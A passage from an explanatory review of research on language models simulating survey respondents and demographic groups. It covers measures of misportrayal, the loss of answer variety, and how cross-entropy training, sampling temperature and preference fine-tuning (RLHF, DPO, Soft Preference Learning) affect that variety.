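Real groups differ, and a faithful simulation should preserve those differences. A classifier could probably distinguish real 80-year-olds' posts about health from other people's, and the real posts might also fall towards the persona end of *CoMPosT*'s axis. A researcher therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a simulation is a caricature or an accurate portrait of people who often write about their age. They would also have to score human posts on the same topic and measure how much closer the simulated posts are to the persona end.

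Even then, the axis could miss some stereotypes, because its persona end comes from what the model itself writes about the group when given no topic. In one such text from *CoMPosT*, a simulated woman praised her new vacuum cleaner. A stereotype that doesn't resemble this kind of text can escape the measure. The paper's simulated women had low scores although their posts contained gender stereotypes.

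Lutz and colleagues held that simulated people's self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender, citing a lack of evidence that these traits alone distinguish how real people describe themselves. This is a reasonable default, but it can mislead. Up to 10.5% of the texts by simulated Hispanic people were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups, and the researchers interpreted this as a stereotype of Hispanic people as foreigners. But many Hispanic Americans do write in Spanish, and only a sample of their real bios could show whether 10.5% is too high.

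When researchers have compared models with human benchmarks, the models have usually exaggerated differences or lost variety. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) summarizes large replication projects in which simulated experimental effects were larger on average than the human ones. Wang and colleagues found that model responses were less diverse than people's for every group and type of question they studied. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared ten models with human writers who had answered the same prompts on Reddit, and found that the models' stories were more alike than the human ones. Both human judges and software rated the similarity, so a biased embedding model is a less likely explanation. Each story from the most advanced models resembled something a person might write, so the loss of variety was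 visible only across the whole collection.

Human benchmarks also have a selection problem. A researcher who searches a forum for posts by people who call themselves nonbinary will find the posts in which gender came up, but will miss the nonbinary guitarist who asked about a chord without mentioning gender. The benchmark will then overrepresent talk about gender, so a simulation that does the same will look more realistic than it is. A fair benchmark has to start with people whose identity the researcher knows another way, such as from a survey, and then collect whatever they write.

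## Do models describe groups as their members or as outsiders would?

To test for misportrayal, Wang and colleagues collected two sets of human answers for each of 16 identities. One hundred people with the identity answered as themselves, and another hundred without it answered as they imagined such a person would. The researchers recruited all 3,200 participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies.

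The identities covered race, gender, race and gender combined, age, and disability. In July and August 2023, the researchers had four models answer each question 100 times as a person of each identity "living in America". The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was trained on data from which its makers had removed moralizing answers.

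In one question, the researchers asked what it is like to be, for example, a non-binary person in American society today. In two more, they asked for political views on topics where survey data showed that identity mattered most, such as immigration and gun regulation for the gender identities. They also set annotation tasks, the kind of labelling work that AI developers pay people to do. Participants judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote complaints more positively.

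The earlier answer about being unable to see the border was a response to the immigration question. Answering as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 similarly wrote that its perspectives were "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me". The prompt defined impaired vision to include low vision and colour blindness, so the persona could have been someone who would see the border clearly.

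### The nearest-neighbour measure

The researchers removed words that named the identity, so that a phrase such as "as a woman" could not decide the result. They then turned every answer into an embedding. For each of the model's answers, they found the most similar answer by a member of the group and the most similar one by an outsider. This gives two averages:

distance to members = average distance from a model answer to the nearest member's answer

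distance to outsiders = average distance from a model answer to the nearest outsider's answer

If the averages were 0.35 for members and 0.30 for outsiders, the model's typical answer would have a closer match among the outsiders' imitations than among the members' own answers. A statistical test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Using the nearest answer keeps a group's variety from inflating its measured distance from the model. Members may write about many different things, so most of their answers are far from any one text. Averaging over all members would make the group look distant from the model even if several of them had written almost exactly what the model did.

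Wang and colleagues used five other measures. One found the nearest answer by shared words and word pairs, two averaged the distance over all pairs of answers, and two compared the answers after reducing them to a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons for the question about living with an identity and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to outsiders.

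| Simulated group | Living with the identity (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models were also closer to outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for Generation Z and 26 of 48 for women. The effect did not appear on the annotation tasks, where identity made little difference to human or simulated answers.

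### Limits of the comparison

All 24 comparisons use the same two sets of 100 human answers, so they are not independent evidence. If one set happened to be unusual, all the comparisons would shift together.

In many cases, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so a model whose answers are closer to outsiders' may be making only a small error. The differences were clearer for Black people and Black women, but the researchers do not report consistent misportrayal of either group. The magazine Mother Jones quotes Angelina Wang comparing simulated respondents to a film about Black people with only white writers and even white actors. The comparison illustrates misportrayal, but her study's strongest results concern other groups.

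Some participants may have used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers read eight sets of answers and judged that 6 of the 100 people imitating a non-binary person had probably done so, compared with 2 of the 100 non-binary people. For women, the figures were 8 outsiders and no members, and for men, no outsiders and 5 members. The researchers kept these answers because they found no reliable way to filter them out. The nearest-neighbour measure needs only one close match, so a few AI-written imitations could make outsiders look much more like the models.

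The non-binary participants were also younger than the people imitating them (81 were under 35, compared with 49 of the imitators). Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from age, and the result for non-binary people is less secure than the counts suggest. The researchers did not check for AI-written answers in the sets for White people or people with impaired vision.

### Missing authorship and the use of names

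Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to training data that rarely records the race, gender or disability of the people who wrote it. A blind person's post about a recipe, for example, enters the data with no sign that a blind person wrote it. The words "blind person" appear mostly in text about blind people, and sighted people may write at least half of that text. A prompt that names a group therefore leads the model to draw on text about the group, whether or not its members wrote it.

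This would explain why White people rank first in the table. Many of them treat their race as the norm and seldom mention it, so other people may have written much of the text that does. Other people also often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. But the counts would also fit a simpler explanation. People who have never lived with an identity may have little to say about it beyond generalities, and language models often write in generalities too, so their descriptions could be similar even if the model had learned nothing from outsiders' text.

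Names offer a way to test the authorship explanation, because online text often carries its author's name. The researchers replaced the labels for Black and White men and women with names such as Darnell Pierre and Emily Miller. Using the names of Black men and women often brought the models' answers closer to what members had written, though the match was still not full and there were exceptions, such as Black men in Llama 2. Names helped less for White men and women, which the authorship explanation doesn't obviously predict, since White authors sign plenty of text.

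A name also can't indicate that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so this remedy can't be used for two of the three groups in the table.

Lutz and colleagues tested names on newer models, using surnames with titles, such as "Ms. Hernandez". In every model, names reduced the number of words that set marked groups apart. In one extreme case, a version of the open model OLMo 2 wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt used a label and the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). With names in the same format, it wrote them all in English.

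On survey questions, however, names did not bring the best model's answers closer to the groups' real opinions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.14 whether a direct instruction used a name or a label. Names may therefore remove clichés without making the opinions more accurate. They can also mislead a model. Given a surname associated with Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris.

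### Flattening and temperature

The flattening in Wang and colleagues' study was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose answers tended to cover only three points of the five-point scale across 100 answers. The rating procedure may explain some of this, because people rated their own answers, while GPT-3.5 rated all the models' answers and may have applied the scale more uniformly.

The responses themselves show the loss more directly. When the models answered as non-binary people, they often wrote about the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored. One non-binary participant instead described using both he/him and they/them, and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary. Wang and colleagues attribute this flatness to a training objective that rewards the most likely text. Wizard Vicuna, which wasn't trained to moralize, also gave flat answers, so that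 kind of training can't be the only cause.

Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. The researchers ran GPT-4 at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Its answers contained as many unusual words and word pairs as people's only at 1.4, where parts of them were nonsense. The answers still varied less than people's on the three other measures, which compared meaning and opinion.

### Identity prompts and essentializing

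Researchers sometimes add identities to prompts just to get a wider range of answers, for example when looking for ways a new product could cause harm. Wang and colleagues object that this essentializes identity, or treats it as a fixed, innate trait that makes people different. GPT-4 opened some answers as a Black woman with "Hey sis" or "Oh, honey", and some as a White man with "Hey buddy". *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also lists essentializing identities among the mistakes behind replacing people with models.

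Wang and colleagues tested whether identity prompts were necessary to get varied answers. They asked three open-ended questions, including one about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities, and compared identity prompts with prompts that gave a political leaning, a personality type, a star sign or a short biography mentioning things like pets and favourite meals. In three of the four models, the biographies tended to produce the widest range of answers. This somewhat overstates their advantage, because the answers often repeated details from the biography, but all four models could reach their widest range without prompts that specified race, gender, age or disability.

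A researcher who only wants varied ideas can therefore leave identity out of the prompt, but this does not help a pollster who wants to know what Black women think about health care.

### Evidence from newer models

The four models are now more than three years old. Studies of newer models have mostly compared simulations with what people write about themselves, and did not collect the imitations by outsiders that a replication would also need.

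Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, collected self-descriptions from 126 people in the United States. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek 2.5 then answered the same six questions in the role of people with matching profiles, with the last runs in May 2025. People of all races wrote mostly about work, family and daily life, whereas the models favoured words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), even when the profile included an occupation and relationship status. Part of the contrast may come from the prompts, which stated the person's race, while the survey avoided steering participants towards any topic.

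Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, compared 1,250 real Reddit posts by people with disabilities with posts that language models wrote while simulating such people. Depending on the model, 96% to nearly 100% of the simulated posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the real ones were negative. The models wrote about gratitude, community and personal journeys, while the Reddit users wrote about pain, doctors, jobs and money. GPT-4o mini's posts showed no sign of depression even when the persona had depression.

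The simulated posts resemble a story non-disabled people often tell, in which disabled people exist to inspire others. But the size of the gap between the simulated and real posts is uncertain, because the prompts asked the models to introduce themselves, whereas people often go to such forums for help. About a sixth of the real posts came from a forum about depression. Bombieri and colleagues also cite a study in which models, including Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires as disabled people and gave them less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. Models can apparently portray disability positively in posts but negatively in questionnaires.

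In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how five open models and 193 people rated 50 identity groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the people did, and White heterosexual men more positively. Most people are outsiders to most of these groups, so a model that simply reflected outsiders' opinions should have come closer to the human ratings, unless the human raters were hiding some of their prejudice.

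Newer models can also produce different insider and outsider views on request. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had seven models rate Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch that developed among young people of several ethnic backgrounds. Their ratings were generally less biased when the prompt asked for an insider's perspective than when it asked for an outsider's or specified neither. When asked to respond as insiders, all seven rated Straattaal more positively than Standard Dutch, although people are usually expected to rate standard languages higher. These positive ratings do not necessarily match those real insiders would give.

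### Speaking for others

Wang and colleagues' ethical argument draws on the problem of speaking for others, which the philosopher Linda Alcoff described in a 1991 essay. Members of a group know things from experience that outsiders don't. When outsiders speak in their place, other people act on the outsiders' version, and groups with little power have few ways to correct it. For example, relatives and carers of autistic people have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's preference for accommodation and less stigma was neglected. Researchers have also blindfolded sighted people to learn about blindness instead of asking blind people.

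Some of these harms depend on the simulation being wrong. If simulated autistic respondents gave the same answers as autistic people, with the same disagreements, they would ask for accommodation too. The simulation would not spread outsiders' stereotypes, and it would essentialize less because it would show how much group members differ.

Other harms would remain even if simulations were accurate. A participant can object to a question, raise a subject that nobody asked about or refuse to take part. With a simulation, the researcher gets answers without giving the group any such influence. Wang and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that once prediction is easy, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. James Bisbee, whose feeling-thermometer study found too little variety, told Mother Jones that there is "something first-order wrong" with studying humans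 through simulated ones.

An ordinary poll also leaves out nearly everyone, but the thousand people who answer for millions belong to the population and choose their own answers. How much this difference matters depends on the decision. Few people would feel wronged if a company simulated them to choose a soft-drink flavour, but many might if a city simulated them before deciding whether police should wear body cameras.

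Accuracy also depends on continuing to survey people, because opinions change. Pew's twins missed a fall in Republican approval of Trump that the human panel recorded. If researchers stop surveying a group because its simulation was once accurate, its members can no longer show that the simulation has become inaccurate. Even members' judgements may not settle what a faithful portrayal is. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang and Shi, 2026) reports interviews with 12 users of AI companions about racial personas. The users disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes, and some rejected overt signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive answers.

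How much a group is misportrayed is therefore a poor guide to how much it is harmed. White people had the highest count on the question about living with an identity, but others have rarely spoken in their place. Wang and colleagues consider replacing human participants most serious for questions of that kind, which depend on lived experience. They are more willing to accept it for annotation that would otherwise cost too much, and they see a case for using simulations to supplement human participants in pilot studies or when the material would distress them.

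## Why would a model lose variety before preference fine-tuning?

Wang and colleagues blamed flat simulated answers on a training objective that rewards more likely text, and they expect newer models trained the same way to have the same problem. If they are right, flattening begins in the base model, before any preference fine-tuning. But the objective does not reward a model for leaving out minority answers.

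### What cross-entropy rewards

The usual objective is cross-entropy. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose the text contains 1,000 passages that begin with the same words, and 700 continue with "approve" and 300 with "disapprove". If the model gives "approve" a probability of q, then

average loss = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

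| Probability of "approve" | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |
| 1 | infinite |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "approve" is 0.7, its true share. Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss on each "approve" passage by 0.25 but raises it on each "disapprove" passage by 1.10. Wang and colleagues' argument holds for any single passage, where the best prediction is 100% for whatever comes next, but not for the average over many passages.

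*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general rule that average cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's distribution matches the training data's. A score that counts correct guesses would instead favour a model that always gives the majority answer, as in the earlier two-party example.

Real base models seem to learn frequencies. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) reason that if a model's answers were right 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss, so training should already have made that adjustment. They sampled 50 answers to each question from models of many sizes. When base models answered without reasoning step by step, their confidence nearly always matched their accuracy. However, the questions were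 on trivia and maths, and a model can learn how likely its answer about a capital city is to be right without learning how a group's opinions divide.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested variety more directly by asking models to choose at random between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. For three base models, on average about a fifth of the answers would have had to change to match the stated distribution. One of the three, Qwen2.5, also has a coding version trained on trillions of further tokens of non-instruction text. This error was 0.168 for the coding version, compared with 0.203 for the base model. If the training objective itself erased minority answers, that much extra training should have made the error larger.

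The argument therefore needs another premise. The training text may contain less variety than the population, or the model's answers may not be a faithful sample of what it learned.

### Training text that differs from the population

Cross-entropy training fits a model to the distribution of text, so people who write more have more influence on its predictions. Suppose 70% of a town supports a policy, and supporters write about it three times as often as opponents. Supporters then produce 87.5% of the text on the policy. A model that learns this text perfectly will predict 87.5% support, and the variance of its answers will be about half the human variance (0.109 compared with 0.21). The reweighting used in silicon sampling would not correct this, because the imbalance is among people with the same persona.

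Variety can also increase when some people write more than others. If the opponents write three times as often, support in the text falls to 44%, and the simulated variance is 17% too high. This premise predicts a loss of variety only where people with the more common view write more. It might also explain why Pew's twins so rarely answered "not sure", since people without an opinion on a subject have little reason to write about it.

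These explanations of flattening are all conjecture. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, so the training text certainly omits people, but that doesn't show whether their absence narrows the model's answers. A direct test would compare the opinions in the training text with those of the population, group by group, but the text rarely includes information about who wrote it.

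Training data can also become narrower after the first stage. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example prompts and answers, still with cross-entropy. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the effect using six questions from the World Values Survey in 12 countries. The standard deviation of answers from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was 1.22 times that of human answers. After supervised instruction tuning, in a version called Tulu 3, the standard deviation was 0.59 times the human one, so the variance was about a third of the human variance. The two versions received differently formatted prompts, which may account for part of the drop.

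This is direct evidence that a model can lose variety before preference fine-tuning, but the reason is less certain. If each example prompt comes with one good answer in a similar style, the model will learn to give one answer, because cross-entropy training makes it reproduce its data faithfully. Ziaei did not examine the examples to test this explanation.

### Choosing the likeliest answer

A model can learn the right distribution and still produce uniform answers if the software always picks the likeliest token. Temperature changes the probabilities as follows:

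new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/T)

where T is the temperature and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, a 70/30 split stays as it is. At 0.5 it becomes 84/16, and at 0 it becomes 100/0. A researcher who uses a low temperature to make results repeatable will therefore remove minority answers that the model had learned.

The effect of a temperature of zero on the whole sample depends on the personas. If the model predicts 70/30 for every persona, they all give the same answer. But if it predicts 60/40 for one party and 40/60 for another of equal size, each party becomes unanimous. The total variance is still 0.25, but party now explains all of it instead of 4%. Decoding can thus cause over-determination and exaggerate group differences without reducing the total variance.

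A low sampling temperature probably contributed to Gemini's over-determined answers in *Answering the persona, not the person*, since Gemini ran at a temperature of 0. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini had the same fault at a temperature of 1.

Ziaei varied the sampling temperature of two models that had been through preference fine-tuning on survey answers. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the answers rose from 0.50 to 0.51 times the human value in the first model and from 0.62 to 0.65 times in the second. The change in temperature altered 3.7% of the first model's answers and 7.1% of the second's. Both models already gave nearly all the probability to one answer per question, so random sampling could add little variety.

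GPT-4o can lose variety before the software samples a token, because the model assigns nearly all the probability to one option. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times, at a temperature of 1, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it chose the 70% option every time. On some of their tasks, the gap between the natural logarithms of the two highest probabilities exceeded 14, which gives the second option less than one chance in a million. A 70/30 split has a gap of 0.85.

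Both experiments used post-trained models, so neither measures how much variety decoding removes from a base model. Ziaei's base Llama also ran at temperature zero, and its answers varied more than people's. Some of that variety was error, since its answers matched 50.3% of respondents, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6%.

### Why a best guess varies less than the answers

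Someone who predicts answers from limited information should predict less variety than there is. In the invented town, a forecaster who knew only each resident's housing status and wanted to keep the squared errors small would guess the group average, 2.5 for every tenant and 3.5 for every owner. The guesses would have a variance of 0.25, compared with 1.25 for the real answers. In general,

variance of the best guesses = R² × variance of the answers

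where the best guess is the average answer among people with the same known attributes (the conditional mean). In the town, housing status explains a fifth of the variance, so R² is 0.2. The missing 80% is disagreement among people who look identical to the forecaster.

The forecaster's guesses are a poor sample, even though they are not mistaken. To produce a better one, the forecaster would draw each tenant's answer from the actual distribution of tenants' answers. These draws would vary around 2.5 as much as tenants' real answers do, which would restore the missing 1.00 of variance and bring the total back to 1.25. Fewer individual answers would be right. A model that samples from a correct distribution should therefore lose no variety, however little the persona reveals.

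Ziaei's explanation of the narrowing blurs this distinction. Ziaei states that a model trained with cross-entropy converges to the conditional mean, which varies less than the answers. For a question scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, the conditional mean is the probability of a yes, such as 0.7. The model's probabilities do vary less from persona to persona than people's answers do, but answers drawn using those probabilities have the full variance.

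If a model samples correctly but has learned little about how tenants differ from owners, its predictions for both groups will move towards the town's overall distribution. The gap between the groups shrinks, but the total variety stays the same. This could explain Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models reduced group differences to about 70% of their human size.

It is uncertain whether post-trained models make best guesses. Ziaei's prompt told the chat models to "answer exactly as this person would", which a model could treat as a request for the most probable answer. Suchecki and Florès argue that simulated respondents behave more like judges than like people drawn from a population. They borrow the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge infers something unseen from imperfect cues and may give a cue more weight than it deserves. A forecaster who gave too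 much weight to home ownership in the town might guess 1.5 for every tenant and 4.5 for every owner. The guesses would have a variance of 2.25, more than the real answers have, even though they don't vary within either group.

Overweighted cues would explain why the answers in Suchecki and Florès's study varied several times as much as true best guesses would. Suchecki and Florès use the comparison to describe the answers and do not claim that the models work this way.

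Ziaei's figures also rule out pure best guessing. From about 462,000 survey records, Ziaei estimated that perfect best guesses would have 0.31 of the human standard deviation on average. For the United States, the estimate was 0.41, but the most accurate fine-tuned model had 0.73, so its answers contained variety that best guesses would lack. For Nigeria, the estimate was 0.31 and the same model had 0.11, so its answers omitted differences that it could have predicted from the personas.

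### Statistical models narrow the answers too

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with ordinary statistical models on a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three language models were given each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and predicted the answers to 14 others. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used the same information, while a logistic regression used only the demographics. Both statistical models learned from the answers of about 960 other respondents.

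The paper's "variance ratio" divides standard deviations, so the last column squares it to give the approximate ratio of variances.

| Method | Exact matches (%) | Ratio of standard deviations | Ratio of variances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 47.0 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 58.3 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
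| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The statistical models reduced the variety of answers even though they had no training on internet text and no safety training. The regression, which had the least information, reduced it most, as the formula for best guesses predicts. Ku and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety comes partly from the prediction task, and not only from flaws in language models.

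That conclusion is sound for the statistical models, which gave one best guess per person. It is less certain for the language models, because similar ratios can have different causes. The researchers did not try drawing answers from the random forest's probabilities instead of taking its top choice. If shrinkage were the cause, this would have restored most of the forest's missing variety. They also do not report the language models' temperature. Their prompts included the overall distribution of human answers to each question, which may have helped the language models preserve variety.

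Individual questions give some support for a shared cause. When the question was whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, the standard deviation of the language models' answers was 0.32 to 0.46 times that of people's answers, and the forest's was 0.20 times. For liking of the governing party, which a person's other answers should predict better, the ratios were 0.83 to 1.09 for the language models and 1.00 for the forest. But on independence or unification with China, two language models gave answers that varied more than people's. The three language models averaged only 23% exact matches on that question, compared with the forest's 56%, so much of their variety came from answers that didn't match the person's.

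Ku and colleagues also tested whether safety alignment narrows the answers. In each language model, they removed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. The ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in gpt-oss but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in Qwen and from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma. The share of exact matches in gpt-oss fell from 51.3% to 45.2%, so some of its added variety was probably error.

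If a habit of refusing were a general cause of lost variety, removing it should have made the answers more varied in all three models. But removing it leaves the rest of post-training in place, so the experiment can't show how varied the answers were before preference fine-tuning.

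## How much does preference fine-tuning add?

Ziaei found that supervised fine-tuning can already remove much of a model's variety. Developers usually follow it with preference fine-tuning. Unlike cross-entropy training, preference fine-tuning can reward a model for giving too little probability to an answer that a sizable minority of people give.

### How an 80% preference becomes near-unanimity

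*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) works out how strong this effect would be if the usual procedure for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reached its theoretical optimum.

Raters first see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Suppose a share p of them prefer answer A to answer B. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the Bradley–Terry model, which most of them use, the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

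p = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If a fraction p of raters prefer A to B, a reward model that fits the comparisons exactly has r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if 80% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Finally, the developers train the language model to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

The reference model is usually a copy of the model from before this stage, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The model that maximizes the whole expression gives each answer y the probability

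π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model. For two answers, substituting the reward difference gives

odds of A over B = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues write this as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

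Suppose the reference model gives both answers equal probability, 80% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds of A become 4 to the tenth power, or 1,048,576 to 1, so the fine-tuned model gives answer A 99.9999% of the time. The table shows A's probability for other values, still assuming the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
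| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the last column shows the mildest sharpening in that range.

A better reference model would hardly help. If it had already learned the 80/20 split, the final model would favour the majority answer by 4^11 to 1, or about 4.2 million to 1. The final model would show an 80/20 split only if the reference model favoured the minority answer by 262,144 to 1.

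With an even reference, the result has the same form as the temperature formula, with β in place of T. Preference fine-tuning at a β of 0.1 is then like sampling from the raters' preferences at a temperature of 0.1. But fine-tuning builds the sharpening into the model, so it remains when a researcher samples at a temperature of 1.

The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. If these shares also describe the raters' first choices, the formula gives the minimum wage more than 99.99% when β is 0.1.

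### What the derivation assumes

Real models probably fall short of the optimum this formula describes, because developers train for a limited number of steps and a reward model only approximates the raters' choices.

Preference fine-tuning also assumes that one score per answer can represent everybody's preferences. The reward model has no information about who preferred what, so it can't distinguish a consistent minority from people who clicked the wrong button. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, raters disagree on about 37% of the comparisons, and researchers think much of the disagreement is random error. Sharpening works like a majority vote, which is useful if the disagreement is error but removes the minority's preferences if it reflects real differences of opinion.

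For simulated surveys, the most doubtful assumption is that raters' comparisons resemble the pollster's questions. Raters mostly compare replies an assistant might give its users. They rarely judge whether "approve" or "disapprove" is the better answer from a retired farmer in Ohio. If they did, p would be the share of raters who thought "approve" suited him better, which could be 80% even if only 60% of such farmers approved. The derivation applies to the opinions a chatbot expresses as itself. Extending it to simulated respondents also requires assuming that training that narrows a model's own replies will narrow the replies it writes for personas.

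### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues attribute the sharpening to β's two roles. The Kullback–Leibler divergence equals a cross-entropy, which is large when the model writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability, minus the entropy of the model's own answers. A small β therefore lets the model move away from the reference model, but it also reduces the reward for variety. Setting β to 1 would avoid the sharpening, but the reference model would then count ten times as much, relative to the raters' preferences, as it does when β is 0.1.

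Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α:

average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference

The optimum becomes π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). Ordinary preference fine-tuning sets α equal to β. When α is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability, an 80% preference for answer A leads the tuned model to give A 80% of the time.

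The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The version trained with DPO often reused the same name for the doctor when asked for stories about a doctor and a relative. Raising the temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but filled some with non-words, because temperature flattens every token choice, including those where only one token makes sense. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers. In tests on HH-RLHF prompts, it gave a better combination of diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine pairs of measures.

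Soft Preference Learning also improved calibration on factual multiple-choice questions. DPO had made the model more overconfident than it was after supervised fine-tuning, which is direct evidence that the preference stage worsens calibration, at least on factual questions. Many of the models trained with Soft Preference Learning were better calibrated than the model was before preference training.

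But the best results came from intermediate settings, and quality began to decline at higher ones. The formula suggests that intermediate settings would not restore many minority answers. With β at 0.1, an even reference and an 80% preference, doubling the weight on entropy to 0.2 still gives answer A a 99.9% probability, and quadrupling it gives 97%. The main experiments covered chat, mathematics and factual questions, so they don't show how varied simulated survey respondents would be.

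### Raters' taste for typical text

Preference fine-tuning could also reduce variety when raters have no conflicting opinions. People may prefer familiar wording because it is easier to read, a tendency known as typicality bias. If so, the reward model will learn to favour typical text, and the language model will learn to produce it. The usual source for this idea is Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper on verbalized sampling, a prompting method. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) offers the hypothesis that DPO inherits the typicality bias of its preference data. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) cites Zhang and colleagues as finding that a measure of diversity fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO.

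The same mathematics shows why a slight taste could matter. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters' scores include a small bonus for typicality, a × ln π_ref(y). Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + a/β)

If a is 0.1 and one answer is twice as likely as another under the reference model, raters would choose the more likely one only 52% of the time. But with a β of 0.1, the exponent is 2, which turns a 70/30 split in the reference model into 84/16. If a is 0.5, raters would choose the more likely answer 59% of the time, and with the same β the 70/30 split would become 99/1.

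Typicality bias would therefore make the reference model's likely answers even more likely, whether or not most raters agree with them. It might carry over to simulated respondents more easily than a majority opinion would, since every persona has a typical answer. But that depends on whether raters' preference for familiar chatbot replies extends to familiar survey answers.

### An experiment with only human-written answers

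Most studies of preference fine-tuning can't separate the effect of the preferences from the effect of model-written text, because models usually write the answers that raters compare. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* by using answers that people had written and voted on in online forums, including the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

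The researchers trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 on the same answers under different weights. Equal weights train the model to imitate the full range of answers to each question, while preference weights make popular answers count for more. As the preference weights became stronger, the models gave less probability to human answers they had not seen than they did with equal weights. Favouring unpopular answers had the same effect. Assigning the weights at random reduced the match with human answers at least as much, and it lost the benefit of predicting people's votes.

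This happens because training with equal weights targets the human distribution, and training with any other weights targets a different one. Recruiting more representative raters would not remove the effect, because they would still prefer some answers to others. Preference fine-tuning could preserve the human distribution only if the raters' preferences happened to correct the reference model's errors exactly. Yuan and colleagues looked for this pattern in three preference datasets and found no consistent evidence of it.

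They also ran standard DPO on pairs of human-written answers, starting from a model they had fitted to those answers. The model became better at predicting which answers people preferred, but its own answers moved further from what people write.

This is the clearest evidence that the preference objective can do damage by itself. However, training can also move a model away from the human distribution by making its answers too varied. For example, if 80% of people gave one answer and raters mildly preferred the other, training could bring the model closer to an even split.

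### Comparing base and post-trained models

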